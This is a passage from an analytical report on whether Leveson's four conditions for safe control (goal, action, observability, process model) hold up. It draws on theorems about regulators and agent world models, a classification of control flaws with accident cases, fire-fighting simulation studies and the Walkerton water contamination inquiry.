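Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a more general version that does not require linearity. The environment, which produces the disturbances, must run by itself, unaffected by the controller. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach its target states and stay there. Once it is there, the controller's next state must depend only on its current one. Two states of the whole system that never lead to different behaviour in the controller must count as the same state. Under these conditions, the controller's states change in step with those of the environment, and an observer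 could work out one from the other.

Baltieri and colleagues find one of the formal assumptions "rather difficult to motivate". They also show that one can describe such a controller as reasoning about its environment, but only in a limited way, because it stays synchronized with the disturbance without making real use of what it observes.

The principle applies to only some safety problems. A company that behaves differently when it expects an inspection does not run by itself, so the principle does not cover the agency that inspects it. Many safety constraints also do not require a controller to cancel a disturbance completely. If the only constraint is to keep the pipes from freezing, the heater that leaves the room at 18 degrees is good enough.

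### What capable agents must have learned

Recent theorems about AI agents use a stronger notion of a model, and they derive such a model by assuming that the agent can do many different things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. The paper does not accept a fixed rule from states to actions as evidence of such a model.

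The Google DeepMind researchers assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and does not choose its actions at random. It accepts goals of up to n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's probabilities.

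Suppose we want to know how often a sticky valve opens on command. We give the agent a goal and have it press one of two buttons before the next 100 attempts to open the valve. If it presses A, it succeeds if the valve opens at most 60 times. If it presses B, it succeeds if the valve opens more than 60 times. A competent agent presses the button with the better chance. We then repeat the test with other numbers in place of 60. If the agent switches buttons at around 70, the valve opens about 70 per cent of the time.

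If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can therefore meet their assumptions without having learned about some unlikely transitions. This matters for safety because a rare transition may lead to an accident.

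They also tried a version of the method on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can always choose the best action for the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A thermostat that responds to one reading at a time is more like these agents than like general ones.

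In an earlier theorem, published in 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment, because different causes can be compatible with the same probabilities. By this reasoning, an operator who knows how a plant normally behaves may still not know enough to run it safely after a modification.

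*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. To choose well between buttons A and B, the agent must have the right probability that the valve will open, even if it can never see whether it did.

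This conclusion no longer follows if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes notes that an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Likewise, an operator whose only task is to keep a needle in the green part of a gauge might do it perfectly without knowing anything about what the gauge does not measure.

These theorems concern what an agent has learned about its environment. They do not show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, and they do not give its overseers a model of the agent.

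### How complete a process model has to be

Leveson expects a process model to include the current state of the process, the ways it can change, and how its variables should relate to one another. Each theorem covers only part of this.

| Result | Current state | How the state can change | How the variables should relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Assumed known | Not required | Not required |
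| Wentworth | A probability for each state | Not required | Not required |
| Internal model principle | The state of the disturbance | The pattern of the disturbance | Not required |
| Richens and colleagues | Assumed known | A probability for each transition | Not required |

None of them requires the last part, because they take the goal as given, whereas in STAMP somebody has to derive the goal from the hazards.

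Leveson accepts that no model is ever complete, and requires only that a process model be complete enough that a controller using it does not violate a safety constraint. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to AI, where a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

For the simplified reactor, a model with two states, catalyst and no catalyst, is complete enough as long as an open valve supplies the right amount of water for any flow of catalyst. Suppose the valve can also be half open, and that a slow flow of catalyst requires it half open and a fast flow requires it fully open. The same model is no longer complete enough, because the controller can't use it to choose between the two positions. So whether a model is complete enough depends on the process, the available actions and the constraint.

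It is hard to know in advance whether a simple model is enough. Nobody can judge that a controller can safely ignore the difference between slow and fast catalyst without knowing what that difference does to the reactor. A simple model is therefore safe to use only if someone has checked it against a richer one or against long experience of the process. After an accident, investigators can often name the variable the model lacked, but an engineer designing a controller has to decide which of many variables to leave out.

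### Controls that need no model while they run

Passive controls use almost no information about the process. A mechanical interlock between the reactor's catalyst and water valves does not estimate or predict the temperature. A containment vessel holds back a release whatever caused it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, consider an even simpler case, a doorstop. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model of its environment. Here, a regulator is successful if, from at least one starting point, it keeps the whole system within a set of good states forever. An observer who knows which starting points work can identify the states of the environment compatible with the regulator's current state and treat them as what the regulator "believes" to be possible. The proof shows that these beliefs change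 consistently as new readings arrive.

A doorstop has only one state, so the beliefs attributed to it never change. Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in. They emphasise that the model belongs as much to the observer's interpretation as to the regulator. This makes their theorem more general than Conant and Ashby's, but less useful as a requirement, because if even a doorstop has a model, requiring a controller to have one cannot make a design safer.

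A passive control does depend on its designer's model. The engineer who designs a containment vessel has to estimate the highest pressure a release could produce, and the vessel may burst if the estimate is too low. The designer of the interlock has to know that the reaction needs cooling. If the designer also assumes that an open valve always supplies enough water, the interlock will allow the low flow that overheated the real reactor, and nothing in the interlock can detect the mistake. Someone also has to recheck the design whenever the plant changes, for example when a new product reacts more violently than the old one.

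### How far the model condition holds

Active controllers can rely on a designer's model too. The controller in the earlier reactor example has to order cooling before the excess temperature passes 7.5 degrees. The cooler takes three minutes to start, and in that time an excess of 7.5 degrees, growing by a factor of 1.1 a minute, reaches 10 degrees, the most the cooler can hold steady. A switch set to 7.5 degrees can work without information about the growth rate, the delay or the cooler's power, because the engineer has already used all three to calculate the threshold.

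But suppose a new catalyst raises the growth factor to 1.3. The switch still acts only when the excess reaches 7.5 degrees, and by the time the cooler starts, the excess is more than 16 degrees, past the safety limit of 12. The cooler removes at most 1 degree a minute, so it can't bring the temperature down once the excess passes about 3.3 degrees, where the reaction adds 1 degree a minute. To start the cooler before then, the switch would have to act at about 1.5 degrees. A controller that estimated the growth rate from its readings might have detected the change and acted earlier, whereas the switch keeps its old setting until an engineer changes it.

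Examples like this support the model condition better than the theorem Leveson cites for it does. A defensible version of the condition is that somebody must know enough about the process to choose safe responses. The controller itself needs that knowledge when the process is too varied or changeable for a designer to choose all the responses in advance. It is false that every controller must itself hold a predictive model, because the switch works without one as long as the process stays the same. An observer can describe every successful controller as having a model, but if the condition means only that, it rules nothing out.

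## Does each class of control flaw break one of the four conditions?

A control flaw is a defect in a control loop that can allow the process to violate a safety constraint. Leveson classified these flaws in the 2004 paper and arranged them differently in the 2011 book. Some classes, including missing feedback and wrong process models, break at least one of the four conditions. But the conditions don't cover everything that control requires, because a controller can meet all four and still choose the wrong action, or choose a good one that a second controller then undoes.

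### The two classifications

Leveson compiled the 2004 version by asking how each component of the control loop could contribute to inadequate control. It is a numbered list under three headings.

The first heading, inadequate enforcement of constraints, concerns the controller. Either nobody identified the hazard (1.1), or somebody did but the control actions for it are inappropriate, ineffective or missing (1.2). The second case can arise because the control algorithm does not enforce the constraint (1.2.1), the process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect (1.2.2), or several controllers coordinate badly (1.2.3). A control algorithm is the procedure a controller uses to choose its actions. Engineers write it into software, and people learn it through training, written procedures and experience.

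The second heading is inadequate execution of the control action. A command may not get through, the actuator may not work properly, or the response may come late (2.1 to 2.3). The third is inadequate or missing feedback. The designers may have provided none, the channel may be faulty, the information may arrive late, or a sensor may give wrong information or none (3.1 to 3.4).

In the book, Leveson draws a control loop instead and numbers the places where flaws arise. Number 1 marks a controller's inputs from higher controllers and other outside sources, 2 the control algorithm, 3 the process model, and 4 the actuators and the controlled process. She adds coordination between controllers, which is now one of her three main categories, and the context in which people make decisions. She now discusses feedback under process models instead of giving it its own heading, and she no longer treats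 unidentified hazards as a separate class.

Neither text matches the classes of flaw with the four conditions. In explaining the 2004 list, Leveson cites only the model condition by number, in her discussion of process models. The matches in the "nearest condition" column below are therefore this report's inference.

| Flaw | 2004 list | 2011 diagram | Nearest condition | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
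| Nobody identified the hazard | 1.1 | No separate class | Goal | Batch reactor in England: no instruction tied the cooling water to the catalyst |
| An input from outside is wrong or missing | No separate item | 1 | Depends on the input | Black Hawk helicopters, 1994: a list of aircraft with older radios left them out |
| The control algorithm does not enforce the constraint | 1.2.1 | 2 | None | Ariane 5: engineers kept the Ariane 4 software although the trajectory had changed |
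| The process model is wrong | 1.2.2 | 3 | Model | *Herald of Free Enterprise*: the captain thought the car deck doors were shut |
| The process does not carry out the command | 2.1 to 2.3 | 4 | Action | Three Mile Island: a valve did not respond to the operators' command |
| Feedback is wrong or missing | 3.1 to 3.4 | Discussed under 3 | Observability | Three Mile Island: the indicator showed that power had reached the valve, not that it had moved |
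| Controllers coordinate badly | 1.2.3 | Separate category | None | Collision over Germany, 2002: two pilots followed conflicting advice |
| The context leads people to decide badly | Mentioned, not numbered | Mentioned, not classified | None | Cali: the captain was rushing to start the descent |

The table classifies flaws, and a single accident may involve many of them. Three Mile Island appears twice, and most of the other accidents could too. The investigation of the Black Hawk accident, in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board, identified 130 factors.

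### Where the classes and the conditions match

An unidentified hazard breaks the goal condition, because a controller cannot pursue a constraint that nobody has worked out. A goal can also become incomplete without anyone changing it. The people who analysed the hazards of implanted pacemakers first assumed that every patient would be an adult, lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Later, children received pacemakers too. Leveson discusses this case under control algorithms, because the existing controls might no longer be adequate. But if children faced a hazard that the analysis had missed, the goal also lacked a constraint.

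Failed execution breaches the action condition, since a controller whose commands have no effect can't change the state of the process. This can happen in organizations as well as in machines. Leveson describes a common flaw in development projects, where safety engineers work out the hazards and the necessary constraints but don't communicate them adequately to the designers and testers, so the design goes ahead without the constraints.

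The match is less certain for flaws in the controlled process. In the book, Leveson includes lost power supplies, broken components and disturbances that the controller does not handle in this class. A heater without electricity cannot affect a room at all, so it clearly breaks the action condition. A heater that is too weak for a hard frost still affects the room, so it breaks the condition only if "able to affect the state" means able to affect it enough to enforce the constraint.

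RAAML, an engineering standard, treats the process as a separate source of flaws. It is a language for recording hazard analyses, published by the Object Management Group, an industry body. *STPA Inadequate Process Model Situations Have Spaces in Their Names* (Yeaw, 2021) lists the four classes of flaw in a draft of the standard: inadequate controller decisions, control execution, process behaviour, and feedback and inputs. These classes don't correspond one to one with the four conditions. Judging by the names, a missing goal, a wrong model and a bad algorithm would all count as inadequate controller decisions, while process behaviour has no condition of its own.

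Missing feedback breaks the observability condition, at any level of a control structure. In the aircraft that crashed near Cali, the cockpit displays did not show waypoints behind the plane, so the crew did not realise they had already passed the one they were looking for. Before the loss of *Challenger*, people at NASA had long known that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup. But nobody had entered this in the database at the Marshall Space Flight Center, and the managers who decided to launch did not know it.

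Flawed inputs from outside the loop can affect different conditions. The fighters over Iraq had new jam-resistant radios, whose transmissions the Black Hawk helicopters' older radios could not receive. Commanders had given the fighter pilots a list of aircraft types for which to switch to an older mode, but the list did not include Black Hawks. This omission deprived the pilots of a way to find out who was in the helicopters, so it came closest to breaking the observability condition. If commanders had instead left out an order to identify aircraft before firing, the omission would have broken the goal condition.

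### How lost feedback corrupts the model

If the model condition requires the process model to be correct, a wrong model breaks it. But many models are wrong because feedback is missing or false, so the model and observability conditions are not independent.

Even in 2004, when Leveson gave feedback its own heading, she explained its importance through process models, which controllers use feedback to update. She cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Her book discusses feedback under process models, which matches the order in which the harm occurs. When a sensor breaks, the process may not be affected right away, but the controller's estimate stops following the true state. The danger comes when the controller chooses an action based on that estimate.

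The rest of the model determines how fast the estimate goes wrong. Suppose the sensor fails when the reactor from the earlier examples is 2 degrees too warm and the excess is growing by a factor of 1.1 a minute. A controller that knows the growth factor can calculate that the excess will be 5.2 degrees after ten minutes, while one that has only the last reading will still assume 2 degrees. If extra catalyst enters the reactor after the sensor fails, the first controller's estimate will also be wrong, because neither controller can detect the change.

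The dependence also runs the other way, because a controller needs a model to interpret its readings. Take the instrument that reports the sum of the excesses in the reactor and the storage tank, which read 6 and then 4.2 when the reactor began 2 degrees too warm and the tank 4. Now suppose the controller wrongly believes that the tank keeps 0.7 of its excess each minute instead of 0.5. It solves these equations:

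r + s = 6

1.1r + 0.7s = 4.2

The solution is r = 0 and s = 6, so the controller calculates that the reactor is at the right temperature and the tank is 6 degrees too warm. In fact, the reactor is too warm and getting hotter. The instrument is accurate, and the plant passes the mathematical test for complete observability. A third reading could expose the mistake, but only if the controller compares its prediction, 2.94, with the measurement, 3.42.

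Leveson gives four ways a process model can come to differ from the process. The model may be wrong from the beginning, feedback may be missing or incorrect, the controller may update the model wrongly from correct feedback, or the model may not allow for time lags. Only missing or incorrect feedback is plainly a breach of observability. The Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, misinterpreted signals that its designers had expected. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion, sent an error message. The attitude control software treated the message as flight data, so the onboard computer sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

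This overlap affects what one can conclude from Leveson's claim that accidents, particularly component interaction accidents, most often result from a mismatch between the process model and the process. She supports the claim with examples such as software that raised the landing gear while the aircraft was on the ground, and a computer that overrode the pilots' brakes because it had not registered the landing. Whatever causes a controller to be mistaken about the state of the process, the mistake is an error in its process model. An investigator who looks for wrong models will therefore find them in accidents caused by bad sensors as well as by bad modelling.

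The remedy for a false belief depends on its cause. The captain of the *Herald* believed the doors were shut, but someone may have misinformed him, nobody may have told him anything, or he may have ignored what he was told. A light on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut would help if he lacked information, but might not if he had ignored a report.

### Flaws in the control algorithm

None of the four conditions requires a controller to choose its actions well. Suppose a controller has to keep the reactor's excess below 12 degrees. It reads the temperature exactly, and its model includes the excess growing by a factor of 1.1 a minute and the three minutes the cooler takes to start. But its rule is to order cooling at 10 degrees, the highest excess at which the cooler can hold the reactor steady. By the time the cooler starts, the excess has reached 13.3 degrees, and the cooler can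 no longer stop it rising.

This controller has a goal, an actuator, a correct model and an accurate sensor. It has enough information to work out that it must order cooling before the excess passes 7.5 degrees, but its rule does not use it. A better sensor or model would not prevent the accident unless someone also changed the rule.

Leveson treats the process model as something the algorithm uses, so a controller can have a good model and a bad algorithm. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the "model" is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and under that definition a bad algorithm would break the model condition.

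Leveson does not draw a sharp boundary between the model and the algorithm. In the paper, she writes that some delays require a model that can predict when an action will be needed. In the book, she makes the same point in almost the same words, but says the delays require an algorithm that can make the prediction. A prediction needs both knowledge of the delay and a procedure that uses it, so a controller may fail for lack of either.

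Several of her examples of flawed algorithms could also be examples of flawed models. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but engineers did not change the inertial reference software to suit it. One can describe the software as a procedure that no longer suited the rocket, or as one that contained a false assumption about the rocket's path. In 1998, ground controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun, partly because nobody had told them about a functional change in a procedure for slowing the gyroscopes. They could have followed their old instructions perfectly and still got an unexpected result.

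Leveson calls these cases asynchronous evolution, a term she takes from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. In these cases, one part of a system changes or wears out, and the other parts do not change to match. She recommends that engineers record the assumptions behind an algorithm, so that whoever later changes the process can check whether they still hold.

### Coordination between controllers

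In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany. An air traffic controller and the onboard warning system, TCAS, had given conflicting advice on how to avoid the collision. One pilot followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. According to Leveson, the aircraft would not have collided if both pilots had followed the same source.

The four conditions concern a single controller, and here either source of advice would have been good enough on its own. Checking controllers one at a time can therefore miss the problem. As a simpler example, suppose two operators each read that a reactor is 2 degrees too warm, and each orders enough cooling to lower the temperature by 2 degrees. Both have read the sensor correctly and are right about what their own action will do, but the reactor ends up 2 degrees too cold.

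Each operator's model was arguably incomplete, because it did not include the other operator. Leveson partly takes this view, since she defines a correct process model as one consistent with both the current state of the process and the models that other controllers are using. By this definition, some coordination failures also break the model condition.

An Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore is an example. During the approach, the pilot disconnected his flight director, an instrument that guides a pilot's steering, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the airspeed, as the procedure recommended. But the co-pilot left his on, so the pilot was wrong about the state of the aircraft. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a mode called open descent, which contributed to its crashing short of the runway.

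A similar mismatch occurred over Iraq. The air surveillance officer thought she had to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The air traffic controller responsible for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking aircraft there as well.

Other cases are harder to explain as false beliefs about the process. At an iron and steel plant that Leplat described, a signal meant to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. Neither the furnace department nor the transport department repaired it, because each was waiting for the other. Both departments could have known exactly what was wrong with the signal, but they had no agreement about which of them had to fix it. The goal condition requires a controller to have a goal, but it doesn't specify which of several controllers should have it.

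Leplat thought accidents were most likely where two controllers act on the same process or where their processes meet. He cited a steel industry study in which 67 per cent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment happened in areas of shared activity, although these were a small part of all the areas. This suggests that shared control is dangerous, but it doesn't establish how dangerous, because more work, or more hazardous work, may take place in the shared areas.

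Another researcher, Faverge, suggested that the trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager. This fits the loss of a Milstar satellite, whose launch vehicle received incorrect data from a software load tape. Each group involved in testing assumed that another group was testing the software with the actual tape, and the function that should have coordinated them was far above them in the organisation. That distance may help explain why nobody noticed the test was missing, although one accident can't confirm a general relationship.

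### Time lags and context

The 2004 list puts time lags under process models, execution and feedback. The 2011 diagram shows them at the actuator and in the feedback, and the text also discusses them under algorithms. No condition mentions time, so a controller could meet all four as worded and still respond too late. The simplest fix is to add a deadline to the action and observability conditions and to require the model to include any delay that affects the choice of action.

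Context is harder to match to one of the four conditions. Leveson requires analysts to examine the circumstances that influence decisions wherever a person or an organisation is part of a control loop. In the book, she calls it "premature" to classify these circumstances. She thinks treating values and pressures as further inputs to the controller would oversimplify their role.

The captain near Cali had the goal of landing safely. The other pilot normally verified a new waypoint, which might have caught the captain's mistake, but in the rush to start the descent the captain entered the waypoint without that check. A list of what he wanted, knew and could do would leave out the time pressure.

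Operators also depart from their instructions when nothing has gone wrong. Leveson cites studies, including some of nuclear power plants, which found that operators repeatedly modified their procedures, and that this was reasonable given their workload and the time available. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. But if operators break the same rule every day without an accident, the breach alone does not explain the loss. The written procedure may also differ from the algorithm that people follow, so anyone who assesses a control loop from its documents may misjudge it.

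### Are the conditions necessary or sufficient?

The conditions aren't sufficient, because the controller that orders cooling at 10 degrees meets all of them and still breaks its constraint. We can see what is missing by looking at which actions are safe in each state of the process, such as opening or shutting the water valve in the simplified reactor.

The goal determines which actions count as safe in each state. The action condition, in its stronger sense, guarantees that the controller has at least one safe action available. Observability lets the controller tell apart states that need different actions, and the model lets the controller or its designer work out which action each state needs. If all four conditions hold in time, there is a safe rule for the controller to follow, but the controller may still not follow it. And if a second controller can operate the valve, the safe action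 for each depends on what the other does.

Leveson does claim that another list is complete. She writes that if there has been an accident, at least one of these must have happened: the controller did not provide a necessary action, provided it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon, provided an unsafe action, or provided appropriate actions that the process did not follow. This list is more complete than the four conditions because it describes only what went wrong with the actions and leaves the causes open, so it covers bad algorithms and conflicts between controllers.

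The conditions are not always necessary either. A controller that can safely leave the cooling on all the time doesn't need a sensor, so observability is necessary only when two states need different actions.

Passive controls can work without a controller. On some old railways, a cable operated the signal arm, and if the cable broke, weights pulled the arm down to the stop position. Designers can similarly protect people from a high-power outlet by running the circuit through the access door, so that opening the door cuts the power. A computer could also cut the power when the door opens, but it would need a sensor on the door and a working command to the switch, and either could fail.

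The four conditions come closest to being necessary for active controls, which have to respond differently in different states. In Leveson's list of steps for an active control, detection and measurement require observability, interpretation requires a model, and response requires the power to act. A goal is also necessary, because someone must have decided which states are hazardous. But Leveson also requires the steps to be completed before the loss occurs, and the four conditions don't include a deadline.

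Even for an active control, a breach of one of the conditions does not always lead to an accident. A thermostat with a dead sensor does no harm in a week when the room would have stayed warm anyway. An inspector who finds the dead sensor knows one way control can fail, but not when it will. Even if the thermostat meets all four conditions, the inspector still has to check the rule it follows and whether anyone else is adjusting the heating.

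## How well do people and institutions meet the conditions in ordinary industries?

Most people who control a real process have to learn its delays from experience, whereas an engineer can time how long a cooler takes to start. Berndt Brehmer, the psychologist whose work on delays Leveson draws on, used simulated forest fires to test how well people do this. Institutions can't be tested in a laboratory, but accident investigations can reveal what the people in each part of an organisation wanted, knew and could do.

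### Fighting simulated fires

Participants in Brehmer's experiments play a fire chief. A program called NEWFIRE shows them a forest of 324 squares and eight fire-fighting units. A square turns red when it catches fire, and the fire spreads with the wind. The participant sends out a unit by clicking on it and then on a destination. The unit moves one square per time step, spends another time step getting ready, and then puts out the fire in its square.

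The goal, action and observability conditions largely hold from the start, because the chief has a goal, units to send and a screen that shows where the fire is. Participants still have to learn how quickly the fire spreads and how long the units need. If the chief sends only enough units for the fire's current size, the fire may be too big for them by the time they arrive.

That wait is a time constant, and experimenters can also add dead time or delay the units' reports. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) summarises Brehmer's earlier finding that participants soon learned to cope with time constants by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This is possibly because they could watch the units travel across the screen but had to infer the other delays.

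Researchers have found similar trouble in other simulated tasks. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviews 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997 and reports only one exception to the rule that delays make people perform worse. People tend to forget that an earlier correction has yet to take full effect, so they overcorrect and then have to undo it. In one of the studies, by Brehmer and Allard, participants facing delays did not delegate decisions appropriately, although doing so might have helped them.

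Brehmer and Nählinder varied the delay by changing the distance between the fire and the base, to test whether participants who sent many units had learned the time constants or were just sending whatever units they had. One unit was enough for a close fire, but a distant fire needed four because it would have spread to four squares before they arrived.

In the first experiment, ten students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but they sent three times as many units as necessary to the close fires. They had also moved almost all of their units to new positions before a fire broke out. Brehmer and Nählinder interpret this as a way to avoid learning the delays, since the same response then works for nearly every fire. Many cities similarly require fire stations to be close enough to reach any fire within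 a set time.

In the second experiment, forty other students could not move their units until a fire started. At first they sent as many units to the close fires as to the distant ones. The base burned down in 11 per cent of the trials, compared with 0.7 per cent in the first experiment. The most successful students sent more units to every fire, but they were no better at telling which fires needed them. The screen also updated twice as fast, which may explain part of the difference, although Brehmer and Nählinder doubt it.

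They found no evidence that the students had learned the delays precisely. They leave open whether the students could not learn them or were satisfied with a rule that put out most fires.

Brehmer and Elg used a simpler task in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*. Their 46 students knew that each fire needed either one unit or two, and only had to choose which units to send and where. They practised on 60 fires with feedback and were then tested on 30 without it. For one group, 80 per cent of the practice fires needed two units, and for the other, 80 per cent needed one. In the test, half the fires needed one unit and half needed two.

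| Practice fires | Sent two units when the fire needed two | Sent two units when it needed one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent needed two units | 92 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 80 per cent needed one unit | 73 per cent | 16 per cent |

Averaged over both groups, the students sent the right number of units about three-quarters of the time, so they had learned something about the delays. But if they had had an accurate model, their choices would not have depended on which fires they had practised on. Brehmer and Elg think the students also followed a rule of "better safe than sorry", since sending an extra unit does little harm and sending one too few means losing control of the fire. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the second group sent too few units more often than too many. Both groups tended to choose the number that had usually been right during practice.

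These students often reached their goal with a poor model because they had spare units and could place them in advance. A chief with two large fires and few units could not rely on sending more units than a fire needed. A rough model is therefore most useful where extra action takes few resources and does no harm, such as cooling that a plant can leave on all the time.

People may also control a system better than they can describe it. In several studies that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed, practice improved participants' performance but not their answers to questions about the system. One researcher gave participants more practice and found that performance and answers improved together. An interview may therefore miss some of what an operator knows, particularly if the operator is new to the job.

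All of this evidence comes from short experiments, many of them with students. Elg points out that the tasks in most such studies are new to the participants and do not come from real problems. Train dispatchers deal with the same kinds of delay every working day. Bengt Sandblad and Anders Jansson of Uppsala University study dispatchers' work in terms of goals, models, observability and controllability, which correspond to Leveson's four conditions.

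The four conditions help to separate faults that need different remedies. Suppose a dispatcher's screen shows which stretch of track a train is on but not its speed. The dispatcher has to guess when the train will reach the next junction, and more training might not help much. If the screen does show the speed, but the dispatcher doesn't know how slowly a loaded freight train gains speed, training would help more than a new screen.

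### Walkerton, May 2000

In May 2000, bacteria entered the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. More than 2,300 people became ill and seven died. In an appendix to her 2011 book, Leveson draws on the official inquiry's report and uses the four conditions to describe what went wrong at each level of the province's control structure.

Heavy rain between 8 and 12 May carried bacteria from manure on a farm into Well 5, a shallow well in porous, fractured rock. The town's utility treated the water with chlorine, and a low level of leftover chlorine would have indicated that the contamination was too much for the treatment. Frank Koebel, the utility's foreman, checked the well between 13 and 15 May but did not measure the chlorine.

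On 15 May the utility sent routine water samples to a private laboratory. Two days later the laboratory told the utility's manager, Frank's brother Stan Koebel, that the samples contained *E. coli*. He did not pass this on. When local health officials asked him about the water on 19 and 20 May, he assured them it was safe, although he had begun to flush the system and add extra chlorine.

On 21 May, the health officials advised people to boil their water, without waiting for the results of their own tests, which came two days later. They announced this on local radio, and only about half the residents learned of it that day. The first person died on 22 May.

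According to Leveson, Stan Koebel apparently concealed the results partly because he did not understand that *E. coli* could kill. He also wanted to hide that he had been running Well 7 without a chlorinator. But the bacteria had come in through Well 5, so the practice he was hiding had not caused the contamination.

Government representatives told the inquiry that the utility and its manager were solely responsible, but the inquiry rejected this. The table sets out each organisation's position, based on Leveson's account.

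| Organisation | Duty | Powers | Information | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkerton's utility | Keep enough chlorine in the water to kill bacteria | Add chlorine, choose and shut down wells | Chlorine levels, if staff measured them, and laboratory results | Untreated water was safe to drink |
| Private laboratory | Report results to the utility, the environment ministry and the health unit | Test samples and send out results | Bacteria in the samples | The results belonged to the client alone |
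| Local health unit | Oversee water quality and warn the public | Advise people to boil water | Reports from doctors, the utility and the ministries | It would hear about any bad test results |
| Ministry of the Environment | Enforce the rules for water systems and ensure that operators are competent | Inspect systems, attach conditions to approvals, issue orders | Inspection reports, its own files, some laboratory reports | The utility was correcting its problems |
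| Provincial government | Give the ministries the laws, money and oversight they need | Pass laws and set budgets | Warnings from officials, auditors and the town | The risks were manageable |

### Where each level fell short

The utility had the equipment to control the hazard at most wells, but its staff did not think the hazard was serious. They often drank untreated water at the well sites, and residents pressed them to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste. The inquiry found that some bad practices went back twenty years, including not measuring chlorine daily and writing false figures in the operating sheets. Missing feedback can make a controller's model wrong, but here the causation partly ran the other way, because staff who thought the water was safe anyway had little reason to measure the chlorine.

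The utility's elected commissioners were supposed to supervise its operations but concentrated on its finances. In 1998 they received an inspection report that described serious problems. They asked Stan Koebel for an explanation and accepted his promise to fix the problems.

The laboratory had the clearest evidence of the danger because it had found the bacteria. It told only the manager, because it did not know about the provincial guideline on reporting bad results and thought it improper to send them to anyone but the client. Until 1996, government laboratories had done this testing and shared the results with the relevant agencies. That year the province closed them and left the testing to private laboratories, without legally requiring them to notify anyone.

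The utility had switched to this laboratory only in May 2000. From January to April, its previous laboratory had repeatedly found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting into the supply, and had notified the Ministry of the Environment five times. Each time, the ministry phoned the utility and accepted its assurance that it was fixing the problem. The ministry did not tell the local medical officer of health, though Leveson says it was legally required to. In May, the manager received the new laboratory's warning and did not pass it on.

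The health unit had asked the ministry for an assurance that it would continue to hear about bad results, and it received one in writing and at a meeting. When no reports came, it assumed that the water was fine. The health unit could not tell whether the tests were clean or nobody was passing on the bad results, a difference that control theory would call unobservable. A monthly report, even when all the tests were clean, would have let the health unit notice when the reports stopped.

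The Ministry of the Environment, by contrast, had much of the information within reach. Its files recorded that Well 5 was vulnerable to surface contamination, but they were hard to search and nobody had told the inspectors to look. The inquiry concluded that inspectors would have discovered the chlorine problem if they had read the utility's operating sheets properly, but nobody had told them to read those thoroughly either. If the observability condition requires only that a controller be able to determine the state of the process, the ministry arguably met it, even though it did not use that ability.

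In 1994 the province amended its guidelines to call for continuous chlorine monitoring at wells like this one. The ministry had no programme for reviewing wells it had already approved, so it did not apply the new guideline to Well 5, which dated from 1978. Leveson thinks automatic monitors and shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths and illness. The ministry could also have ordered the utility to comply after the 1998 inspection, but it relied on voluntary compliance and never scheduled a second visit. By then the province had cut the ministry's budget by 42 per cent and laid off 900 of the 2,400 people who monitored and enforced environmental rules.

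The provincial government had the widest powers and plenty of warning. In 1998, Walkerton's council wrote to the premier asking the province to resume testing municipal water, and received no reply. In January 2000, ministry officials reported that privatisation had left no mechanism to ensure that the ministry and local medical officers heard about problems. The inquiry found evidence that senior members of the government considered the risks manageable, but no evidence that anyone had properly assessed them.

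The province's main problem seems to have been its goal, which was lower spending and less regulation. A better sensor would hardly have helped, because the province ignored the information it had. Leveson reports that senior officials warned in 1997 that cutbacks could expose the ministry to lawsuits after an environmental accident. The government responded by calling a meeting about how to protect itself from liability and then passing a law that blocked such suits, which did not address the risk to the water.

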